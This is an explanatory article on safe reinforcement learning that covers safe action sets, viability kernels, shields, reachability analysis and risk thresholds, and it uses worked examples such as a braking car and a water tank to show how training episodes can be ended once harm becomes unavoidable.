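# Using safe action sets to end reinforcement-learning episodes before harm occurs

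## What a safe action set is and why it can become empty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Some errors cause harm, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a pedestrian. Harm often becomes unavoidable before it occurs, because the agent has reached a situation where every available action leads to it. The agent's safe action set, which contains the actions that would still let it avoid harm, is then empty. The training program can end the attempt at that point and score it as if the accident had happened. This technique, called early ending, uses an idea that mathematicians and roboticists developed before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it.

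### States, rewards and episodes

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe the standard setting. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. For a car this might be its position, its speed and the position of a pedestrian ahead. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present onwards:

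R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a penalty for a crash shrinks in the same way. The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent gets by following that policy from that state.

Training usually proceeds in episodes, separate attempts that each begin from a starting state. When a robot is learning to walk, an episode may end because the robot has fallen, which ends the task, or because time has run out while it was still walking. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments, calls the fall a "termination" and the time limit a "truncation". Before version 0.26, Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, reported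 both with a single "done" signal.

Learning suffers when an algorithm confuses an episode that ended in a failure, such as a fall, with one cut off by a time limit. Most algorithms improve their estimate of a state's value by moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After a fall there is no future reward to estimate, so the learner uses only the reward just received. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that when a time limit cuts off a task that would otherwise have continued, the learner should still add the estimate for the next state. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained only in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

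Ending an episode early to prevent harm resembles a time limit, because the designer stops the episode while the task could physically continue. But the harm would come after the stop, so the learner has to treat the stop as a termination, with a terminal penalty in place of all later rewards.

### How harm becomes unavoidable

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the problem with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One has not hit the pedestrian yet but will, even if it brakes at once. The other still has room to stop. A car loses its safe actions gradually as it approaches. Far from the pedestrian, the driver can accelerate, coast or brake and still avoid a collision later. Closer in, accelerating no longer leaves room to stop, then coasting doesn't, and finally even braking doesn't, so no safe action is left.

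A safe action set can be large or small as well as empty. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) uses that size to measure safety. Its smallest example is a hovering spaceship with five states, in which gravity is stronger near the ground and the fifth state is a crash. In the third state, exactly one action avoids a crash both now and later. In the fourth, the ship is still in the air, but the safe action set is empty because no available thrust can prevent a crash.

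The trap can be much harder to see than a short braking distance. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes a small simulation of a gas turbine in which more fuel earns more reward but can also set off a damaging vibration, the "humming". Each step multiplies the humming by roughly twice the fuel setting, so it grows whenever the setting is above 0.5, and the controller can change the setting by only 0.05 per step. A turbine running at 0.9 with humming at 1 earns a reward above 3, far from the danger threshold of −1. Yet even if the controller cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step from then on, the humming grows nearly tenfold before the setting reaches 0.5, and the reward falls below −1. Cutting more slowly makes the humming worse. No choice of actions can therefore keep the turbine out of danger, but an agent that judged this state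 by its current reward would rate it as excellent.

### Harm states, safe actions and the viability kernel

A harm state is a state that the designer has declared unacceptable, such as a collision or a fall. Engineers can often list these without knowing how the system moves. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some way of acting avoids harm forever, and it takes more work to find. When actions have predictable results, an action is safe if it leads to a state inside the kernel, and the safe action set of a state consists of all such actions. A state that lies outside the kernel but is not a harm state has an empty safe action set. If it had even one safe action, the agent could take that action and avoid harm forever, so the state would belong to the kernel.

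A safe action must leave the agent able to take further safe actions. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a rule forbids only actions that cause harm at the next step, the agent can obey it at every step until it reaches a state where no action satisfies it. The car could accelerate towards the pedestrian, and each action would be allowed as long as the next position was clear of the pedestrian. The rule would forbid an action only at the last step, when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

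Some theoretical work rules out empty safe sets by assuming that every state has a known safe action. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop that assumption and allow random outcomes. They exclude an action from the safe set if it has any chance of leading to a state from which harm is no longer completely avoidable. With random outcomes, an empty set means that no action guarantees safety, not that harm will follow. A robot on a windy ledge might have no perfectly safe action and still get across nearly every time. If training ended every such episode and scored it as a fall, the robot would learn to avoid ledges it could usually cross.

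In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the kernel likewise contains only states from which the agent can avoid failure with probability one. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues use a looser definition in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026): a state is viable if some policy keeps the system out of harm for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. They limit the number of steps because safety can't be guaranteed forever when random disturbances can be arbitrarily large. The looser definition is usually more practical for ending episodes early, but the designer must choose δ and T.

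Thomas and colleagues assume that harm occurs within a fixed number of steps after the agent enters a state with no safe action. For the car, the time it needs to stop completely limits how far ahead the agent must look. The assumption excludes systems that can drift towards failure for an arbitrarily long time, because a short search would miss the danger.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) raise a more basic objection in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that safety cannot be a property of states or actions because it depends on the whole policy, including how often the policy visits a state. In their counterexample, two policies take the same action and pass through the same state, but one meets a safety level of 80% while the other is certain to end in a trap. This objection matters little for a definition that requires only that some safe way of acting remain, since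 the shared state has one. It becomes a real problem when a designer tolerates a little risk in each state, because small risks accumulate over repeated visits and a state-by-state test does not add them up.

Moldovan and Abbeel also require more than avoiding harm. They define safety as being able to return to the starting point with a chosen probability. The spaceship's third state is inside the viability kernel because the ship can stay there indefinitely without crashing, but it would not meet this definition because the ship can never climb back.

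### Origins and names

The viability kernel comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that began in the 1970s and studies how systems can evolve while staying within limits. Roboticists met the same problem in motion planning, where a fast robot can follow a path clear of obstacles and still get too close to an obstacle to turn away. They spoke of "obstacle shadows" and "regions of inevitable collision". Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, formally defined such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Their definition covers moving obstacles, so a stationary robot can be in such a state if something fast is coming towards it.

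In reinforcement learning, Geibel defined risk in 2001 as the probability of entering an undesirable state. Geibel and Wysotzki developed this into a method with "error states", at which the agent's control ends. One example was a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. They thought it inappropriate to combine the damage from an explosion and the plant's yield in a single sum. A large negative reward for error states would generally make the agent avoid them, but the designer would not know how likely an explosion was. Their episodes still continued until the agent reached an error state. Hans and colleagues called a transition "fatal" if its reward fell below a safety threshold. They also named the earlier point of no return, calling a state "supercritical" if no policy starting there could guarantee that a fatal transition would never occur.

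Later papers use several other names for a state with no safe action, though their definitions differ in some borderline cases. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses "infeasible" for states outside the largest feasible set. Its example is a speeding vehicle close to an obstacle. "Dead-end" is another common name.

| Name | Used by | Difference in meaning |
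|---|---|---|
| Inevitable collision state | *Inevitable collision states* | The only harm is a collision |
| Supercritical | Hans and colleagues | No policy can guarantee safety, though harm may not follow |
| Unviable | Heim and colleagues, Massiani and colleagues, Eisele and colleagues | Massiani and Eisele include the harm states |
| Irrecoverable | Thomas and colleagues | Every sequence of actions leads to harm |
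| Infeasible | Yu and colleagues | Includes the harm states |
| Potentially unsafe | Xiong and colleagues | Every action carries some chance of eventual harm |

The word "safe" causes more confusion than any of these terms. Eisele and colleagues call every state safe unless it is a harm state, so a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground is still in a safe state. Thomas and colleagues would call the same state unsafe.

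### Neighbouring methods

Safe exploration aims to let an agent gather experience without causing damage while it is still learning. For example, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) starts with a working controller and adds small random variations to its actions. When the agent reaches unfamiliar states, the original controller takes over.

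Shielding puts a component called a shield between the agent and the system to remove or replace unsafe actions before they take effect. The safety filter of Eisele and colleagues similarly substitutes the nearest action that it classifies as viable. A shield cannot find a safe replacement once the safe action set is empty.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Yu and colleagues object that such a limit averages the danger over a whole trajectory, whereas a car must keep its distance at every moment. The strength of this objection depends on how the cost is defined. If an episode costs 1 when it ends in harm and 0 otherwise, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the expected cost is the probability of harm. Safe driving earlier in the episode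 then cannot offset a crash, but the limit still permits harm in some fraction of episodes.

Early ending changes the experience the agent learns from but does not restrict its choice of actions. Many experiments, including those of Thomas and colleagues, already end an episode when harm occurs. Early ending stops the episode sooner, when harm becomes unavoidable, which brings the penalty closer to the mistake that caused it. It can work alongside a shield, which handles the states where a safe action remains. Eisele and colleagues also end some simulated episodes before any harm, but they do so when their learned model of the system becomes too uncertain to trust, and a safe action may well still exist.

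To end episodes early, the designer first has to declare the harm states, since every later decision depends on them. The next step is to find the states with no safe action, by calculation if the system's behaviour is known and by learning from experience if it is not. If outcomes are random, the designer also has to set a tolerance for risk to determine which safe action sets count as empty. It makes sense to end episodes and fix the terminal penalty only after these steps. The necessary size of the penalty depends partly on how long the harm takes to arrive. Outside a simulator, a real car can keep moving after the episode ends, so someone must decide what it should do in the time that remains. Testing comes last and has to cover the method for finding these states as well as the trained agent, because an agent can learn the wrong lesson from an episode that ended by mistake.

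## Calculating safe action sets from a known model

If the designer has declared the harm states and knows where each action leads, a computer can work out every safe action set before training begins. It works backwards from the harm states. It first finds the states from which every action leads to a harm state, then the states from which every action leads to a harm state or a state already found, and continues until it finds no more.

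### The backward recursion

The calculation has four steps:

1. Put all the harm states into a set called U.
2. Check every state outside U. If all the actions available there can lead into U, add the state to U.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. For each state still outside U, list the actions that cannot lead into U. These are its safe actions.

The states that step 2 adds have no safe action, and the states that remain outside U form the viability kernel.

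Xiong and colleagues use this recursion for what they call step-wise violation constraints, under which a very safe step cannot make up for a harmful one. They give every state a cost and treat it as a harm state if the cost exceeds a threshold. Their episodes last H steps. If Δₕ(s, a) stands for all the states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s at step h, then U at the last step contains just the harm states, and at each earlier step

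Uₕ = Uₕ₊₁ ∪ {s : for every action a, Δₕ(s, a) overlaps Uₕ₊₁}

The safe action set of a state s at step h contains every action a for which Δₕ(s, a) does not overlap Uₕ₊₁. Xiong and colleagues prove that there is a policy that never reaches a harm state if and only if the starting state lies outside U₁.

Because their version counts steps, it ignores any harm that would arrive after step H. A car two steps from a crash would count as safe if the episode had one step left. This is a mistake if the time limit exists only for training and the real task continues past it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that repeats the calculation until nothing changes, which accounts for harm at any future step. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

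### A braking car

A car drives towards a wall. Its state is (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, both whole numbers. At each step the driver lowers the speed by 1, holds it or raises it by 1, but the speed can't go below 0. The car then moves forward by its new speed, w, and collides if the remaining distance, d − w, is 0 or less.

U starts with the collisions alone. On the first pass, a state joins if even braking brings the car to the wall in one step. At speed 4, braking moves the car forward by 3, so distances 1, 2 and 3 join. The second pass adds the states from which every action leads to a collision or to a state from the first pass, and so on:

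| Speed | Pass 1 adds distances | Pass 2 adds | Pass 3 adds | Pass 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | none |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 10 |

The state (6, 4) joins U on the third pass because braking leads to (3, 3), holding leads to (2, 4) and accelerating leads to (1, 5), all of which are in U by the end of the second pass. From (7, 4), braking leads to (4, 3), which never joins U, so (7, 4) stays outside U with braking as its only safe action.

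There is also a shortcut for this example. Once the driver has chosen a new speed w, the car covers w in this step. If the driver brakes at every later step, it covers w − 1, then w − 2, and so on down to 1. These distances add up to w(w + 1)/2, so an action is safe exactly when d > w(w + 1)/2. At speed 4 the rule gives:

| State | Brake to 3 (needs d > 6) | Hold at 4 (needs d > 10) | Accelerate to 5 (needs d > 15) |
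|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 4) | safe | safe | unsafe |
| (7, 4) | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| (6, 4) | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

A driver who brakes at every step from (6, 4) passes through distances 3 and 1 and hits the wall on the third step. Holding the speed or accelerating causes the collision one step sooner. With early ending, the episode stops at (6, 4).

The number of the pass on which a state joins U equals the longest time the agent can delay harm from that state. The designer will need this number when setting the terminal penalty.

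The safe action set also depends on which actions the model includes. If the driver could lower the speed by 2, the car could go from (6, 4) to (4, 2) and then stop 4 short of the wall. An empty safe action set means that none of the modeled actions is safe, so a model that omits actions can make a state look more dangerous than it is.

### What "can lead" means when outcomes are random

If outcomes are random, the word "can" in step 2 needs a definition. Xiong and colleagues count any outcome with a nonzero probability. Koenighofer and colleagues get the same result by replacing chance with an opponent who picks the worst possible outcome. In their example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in wind. From one cell of the map it can head north or east, and the wind could blow it into a building either way, so the cell goes into U even if such gusts are rare.

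*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) reaches this reading through rewards. It subtracts a penalty for damage from the agent's return and lets the penalty grow without limit, so any policy with some chance of causing damage has a value of minus infinity, whatever other rewards it collects. It separates the penalty's part of the value from the ordinary rewards. For each action, that part is 0 if the agent can still avoid damage with certainty after taking it, and minus infinity if it can't. In a state with no safe action, that part is minus infinity for every action.

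This definition can be extremely strict. Suppose the car's brakes sometimes slip and leave the speed unchanged. A car at speed 1 and distance 10 whose driver keeps braking will hit the wall only if the brakes slip ten times in a row. If they slip 1% of the time, the chance is one in 10²⁰. The state still joins U because the collision is possible. So does every other state in which the car is moving, at any distance, and the only safe action is to stay parked. A training program that used this definition to end episodes would end each one as soon as the car moved.

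The designer could instead add a state to U only if every possible outcome of every action lies in U. U then contains only states from which harm is certain within a limited number of steps. For the car with slipping brakes, this gives the same table as before, because the brakes might always work. Harm is possible but not certain from the states that are in the strict set but not in this smaller one. Deciding which of those states belong in U requires a probability threshold, which some shields use.

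### Classical shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the same sets to restrict the agent's actions during training. It treats safety as a game in which the environment chooses what happens, the system responds, and the system loses if it reaches a harm state. The states from which the system can always win form the "winning region", which is the viability kernel when the environment behaves as badly as the model allows. The shield permits only actions that keep the game inside that region.

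The worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, while up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94. The game has 602 states, each of which includes the water level and how long the valve has held its setting, because the safe actions depend on both.

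If a shield's model is correct and the episode starts in a safe state, the safe action set is never empty. The first state lies in the winning region, so it has at least one action that keeps the game there whatever the environment does. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in the region, and the same reasoning applies to it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield "cannot deadlock". Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for any method that lets the agent take only verified actions, except for the last state of a fixed-length episode, which needs no safe action because nothing follows it.

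Koenighofer and colleagues tested such a shield in a simulated grid where a drone delivers packages while a second drone may try to hit it. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned about as much reward but only after many violations. Ending episodes early would not have affected the shielded agent, because it never reached a state where an episode should end. Early ending is useful when there is no shield, or when one of the shield's assumptions fails.

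### How the guarantee fails

The guarantee fails if an episode starts in an unsafe state. Training programs often start episodes in random states to give the agent more variety. If the braking car starts at a random speed from 0 to 5 and a random distance from 1 to 20, 20 of the 120 possible starts have an empty safe action set. The designer can use the recursion to exclude those 20 starts beforehand.

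Errors in the model are harder to catch because the shield may find a safe action when none exists. Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 1 too high, so the car is at (6, 4) but the shield receives (7, 4) and finds that braking is safe. As the driver brakes, the distance readings fall to 4, 2 and then 1. The shield finds a safe action each time, but the car hits the wall with the sensor still reading 1. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the real system does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. This is consistent with their guarantee, which covers only environments that match the model, but it means that the shield can fail to warn of harm when the model is wrong.

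Xiong and colleagues also cover the case where the agent has to build the model from experience. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts with no recorded outcomes for any action and so treats every action as safe. It adds each new outcome to the model and reruns the recursion before each episode. With high probability, its estimate of U contains only true members of U, though it may miss some. The total violation, the excess cost added up over all steps, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. It can't be zero from the start, because an agent with no model of its environment has to discover where the harm is. When SUCBVI finds an empty safe action set, it ignores safety and picks the action with the highest estimated reward, whereas early ending would stop the episode there.

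Disturbances outside the model have a similar effect. If the brakes slip once at (7, 4), the car moves to (3, 4), where no action is safe. The designer can add slipping to the model, but then the strict definition of "can" may leave almost nothing safe. Traffic is an extreme case, since another driver could swerve into the car at nearly any moment. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often weaken the safety requirement to exclude unavoidable harm caused by others.

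The last common source of error is a coarse abstraction, in which the model groups many real states into one. Suppose the designer groups the car's distances into 1 to 5, 6 to 10, and so on. To never approve an unsafe action, the calculation has to allow for the car being anywhere in its group. At speed 4 it then flags every distance up to 15, although the correct limit is 6. The error is so large because the uncertainty about the car's position grows at each step.

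A calculation that checks only the middle of each group makes the opposite mistake. The middle of the group from 6 to 10 is 8, where braking is safe, so the calculation wrongly passes (6, 4). At speed 3 it flags nothing, though distances 1, 2 and 3 all lead to a collision.

### Continuous states

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list every state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability deals with this by using a function that gives each state a number, its value, instead of a yes or no. A margin function ℓ(x) measures how far state x is from harm, and is zero or negative in the harm states. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs from x onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. If V(x) is zero or negative, the controller can't guarantee safety.

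The calculation again runs backwards. At the final step K, the value equals the margin. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the earlier steps as

V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state, k + 1) )

The outer minimum keeps the lowest margin, so a later recovery cannot cancel a collision. For the braking car with no disturbances, the recursion converges to V = d − v(v − 1)/2 when the car is moving. The states (11, 4), (7, 4) and (6, 4) have values of 5, 1 and 0. If the driver braked from now on, the car would stop at a distance of 5 from the first state and 1 from the second, but would collide from the third. An action is safe if the next state has a positive value, which is equivalent to d > w(w + 1)/2. Some papers, including *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability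 in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), reverse the sign, so that a positive value means danger.

When time is continuous as well, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, write as

∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) = 0, with H(x, p) = max over actions of min over disturbances of p · f

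Here f is the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the slope of the value function, so their product is the rate at which the value changes. Solvers compute the value numerically on a grid. The states with V ≤ 0 form the "backward reachable tube". *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the set of states outside the tube converges to the viability kernel as the time horizon grows. The system may still avoid failure from a state inside the tube if the disturbance is milder than the worst case.

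The main difficulty is the size of the grid. With 31 points for each variable, a system with four variables needs 923,521 cells and one with six needs about 890 million. Ganai and colleagues found that engineers had used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* gives a similar limit and calls grid methods impractical for real-time use. For small systems, Weekly and Bayen have since overcome the speed problem with a solver that handles a four-variable pursuit problem with about a million cells in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A robot could therefore recalculate the tube as the wind or its surroundings changed. However, the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a walking robot has many more than four.

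Koenighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out every variable that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Shields for systems with discrete states can then cover billions of states. Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the value, as Feng and colleagues did on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

A control barrier function avoids the grid altogether. It is a formula B(x) that is positive only in some region free of harm states. From every state in the region, there must be an action that stops B from falling too fast. In a system with discrete steps, the condition is

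B(next state) ≥ (1 − α) B(present state)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that starts in the region and always obeys this condition never leaves it, because B stays positive. The controller only has to check the condition for the present state, which is quick. The difficulty is finding a suitable formula. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as barrier functions and tested them on systems with up to 16 dimensions, according to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026).

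The condition can forbid safe actions. Suppose the designer uses the car's exact value V as the barrier and sets α to 0.5. Holding the speed at (11, 4) would cut the value from 5 to 1, and the condition requires at least 2.5, so it forbids that action. Braking keeps the value at 5, so the safe action set is smaller but not empty. A poor choice of formula is worse. The formula B = d − v² is a valid barrier for the car, but at speed 4 it is positive only beyond distance 16. A detector that flagged every state where B was not positive would raise false alarms at that speed for all ten distances from 7 to 16.

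### Which errors matter for early ending

Most of these methods rule out misses but allow false alarms. The actions that Krasowski and colleagues verify are always a subset of the safe ones, so their check may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one. Hamilton–Jacobi methods assume the worst disturbance, which Ganai and colleagues say can make them excessively conservative. This is sensible for a shield, because a false alarm reduces the reward somewhat, whereas a miss can cause the harm.

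Errors have different consequences when the calculation is used to end episodes rather than to shield the agent. A false alarm teaches the agent to avoid a state it could have escaped from. After a miss, the episode continues until the harm occurs, as it would have without early ending. In a simulator, this only wastes some steps and delays the penalty. Because a shield's sets are cautious, a designer who reuses them to end episodes will tend to end too many. It is better to end episodes only in states from which harm is certain, even if this misses some, and keep the cautious sets for the shield.

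### An example from hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the recursion to a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The agent chooses one of five angles of attack and one of four throttle settings, which gives 20 actions. The five hard limits are maximums for air pressure on the vehicle, structural load, heating rate and Mach number, and a minimum of Mach 4, below which the modelled engine gives no thrust.

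Rastgoftar divided the states into about 10,000 groups. An action counted as safe if it respected the hard limits and led to a group that had not been removed. Before training, a program repeatedly removed every group that had no safe action. The agent then learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, but it could choose only safe actions. The update rule also ignored unsafe actions, so that a high estimate for one could not inflate the value of the state before it.

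Episodes lasted up to 400 steps, and each usually began where the last had ended, so that the agent could practise long recoveries. If the aircraft violated a hard limit, it was reset to normal cruise at 35,000 metres and 2,500 metres per second. This reset would never have been needed if the safe action sets had been exact for the simulated aircraft.

The results consist of one simulated flight, which began with the flight-path angle outside the desired range of 5 degrees either side of level. The aircraft returned to the desired range of altitude, speed and angle, stayed there, and broke no hard limit. This shows that the method can run on a problem of this size. The study does not report how many violations occurred during training or compare the method with an unshielded agent, so it does not show how much safety the method adds.

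The guarantee is also weaker for the aircraft than for the simplified model, because the program tested only one representative state in each group. Other states in the group might break a limit under an action that passed the test. The car calculation that checked only the middle of each group missed (6, 4) in much the same way.

False alarms are also possible. The vehicle model allows angles of attack down to −5 degrees, but the lowest on the agent's list is 3 degrees, so the aircraft may have been able to escape some of the removed states at angles the agent couldn't choose. Rastgoftar's formal definition removes groups from which the aircraft can't stay within the hard limits, but the account of the simulation removes groups from which it can't safely reach a goal region. The second rule could discard states where the aircraft could fly safely forever without reaching the goal. Ending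 training episodes in those states would penalise the agent for harm that was not going to happen.

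## Setting risk thresholds and cost budgets

When outcomes are random, forbidding any chance of harm can rule out almost every action, as it did for the car with slipping brakes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. A zero-tolerance shield allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. To get useful behaviour, the designer has to decide how much risk to allow.

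### The risk of an action

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present Tempestpy, a software library that calculates shields from a model of the environment. It defines the risk of an action as the chance of harm if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable chance of harm from s′)

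The designer sets a threshold δ, and the safe action set contains every action whose risk is at most δ. If no action qualifies, Pranger and Könighofer call the state "dangerous". The shield then falls back to the least risky actions available.

The braking car shows what the threshold does if its brakes slip 1% of the time. To stop from (7, 4), at distance 7 and speed 4, the car needs four successful brakings in a row. The chance of that is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so braking there has a risk of 3.9%. The same calculation for other states and actions gives:

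| State | Risk of braking | Risk of holding | Risk of accelerating | Safe at δ = 1% | Safe at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 4) | 0.06% | 3.9% | 100% | brake | brake, hold |
| (7, 4) | 3.9% | 100% | 100% | none | brake |
| (6, 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% | none | none |

With a threshold of 1%, both (7, 4) and (6, 4) are dangerous. At (7, 4), the fallback rule selects braking, which nearly always works. At (6, 4), however, all three actions are equally risky, so the rule permits all of them, including accelerating into the wall.

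Ending an episode early at (7, 4) and scoring it as a crash would treat a 3.9% chance of harm as a certainty, overstating the danger by a factor of about 25. A designer can avoid this by setting a low threshold for the shield and a much higher one for deciding that an episode is lost.

Tempestpy can apply the shield in two ways. A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm a list of permitted actions to choose from, so the algorithm must be able to accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces unsafe choices. This works with any algorithm, but the agent may learn from the results of actions it did not choose, which can bias its learning.

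Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a library of simple environments, and averaged the results over five runs. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south depending on how the tile tilted. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

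In the other grid world, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary would make the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the adversary caught it more and more often. A threshold of zero worked here because the agent could always stay out of the adversary's reach, whereas beside the lava it could often slip whatever it did.

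### How small risks add up

The risk of harm over a whole episode can be much higher than the threshold set for each action. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, its chance of avoiding harm throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the total risk is about 63%. To keep the total at 1%, each action's risk would have to be about 0.01%.

The definition of risk allows this because it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. But at the next step the agent can take another small risk, and the new calculation leaves out the earlier risk. Moldovan and Abbeel object to judging safety state by state because of this problem.

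Heck and colleagues give an example with three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of harm. The agent can avoid the first two but not the last, and the limit on total risk is 20%. Accepting one of the avoidable hazards brings the total risk to 19%, which is within the limit, but accepting both brings it to 27.1%. A fixed threshold of 20% would permit both, because each looks like a 19% risk when the agent reaches it. The correct rule depends on the past, since the agent may accept the second hazard only if it avoided the first.

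### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

With zero tolerance, a shield can be both safe, meaning that any agent using it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within the limit anyway. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are environments where no shield has both properties.

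In their proof, a coin flip sends a robot to the left or the right room. Each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A robot that would choose the harmful action only in the left room, or only in the right, meets the limit. A robot that would choose it in both rooms is certain to cause harm.

The shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other room. If it blocks the harmful action in the left room, it interferes with a robot that would have been harmless in the right one. If it permits the action on the left, it must block the action on the right to keep the total at 50%, and so interferes with a robot that would have been harmless on the left.

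A shield for a non-zero limit therefore has to rely on some assumption about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues define two simple versions:

- The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those paths. It adds up how far the agent's choices have raised its risk above the lowest achievable level, and it intervenes only when the sum would exceed the allowance. It never interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but it lets some unsafe agents through.
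- The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths. It permits a risky choice only after the agent has been cautious enough to make up for it. It guarantees the limit but may block many harmless choices.

In the example with three hazards, suppose the agent accepts the first one with probability one half. This raises its risk by 4.5 percentage points above the minimum of 10%. The 20% limit allows an increase of 10 points, so the optimistic shield permits the choice. The pessimistic shield starts from the maximum risk of 27.1% and requires the agent to have already reduced it by at least 7.1 points. The choice reduces it by only 4.05 points, so the shield blocks it.

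A third type, the saturated shield, is safe, but permitting any further behaviour would break the limit. In the two-room example, one such shield permits the harmful action only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for finding one exactly. Instead, they start from a shield that permits only the safest actions and add choices from the agent's past behaviour. Before each addition, a program checks that even the most dangerous behaviour the new shield would permit stays within the limit. They can build the shield from a log beforehand ("offline") or update it between episodes ("online"). Updating it during an episode can break the guarantee, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself.

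They tested these shields on the corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. They compared them with δ-shields, a common type of probabilistic shield that evaluates an action by how much it raises the risk above that of the safest action. The table gives the results for the reward-seeking agent in the power management task. Each cell shows the total risk, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. Without a shield, the agent's risk was 47.9%.

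| Limit on total risk | Zero-tolerance shield | δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.0% | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| 5% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 83.9% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
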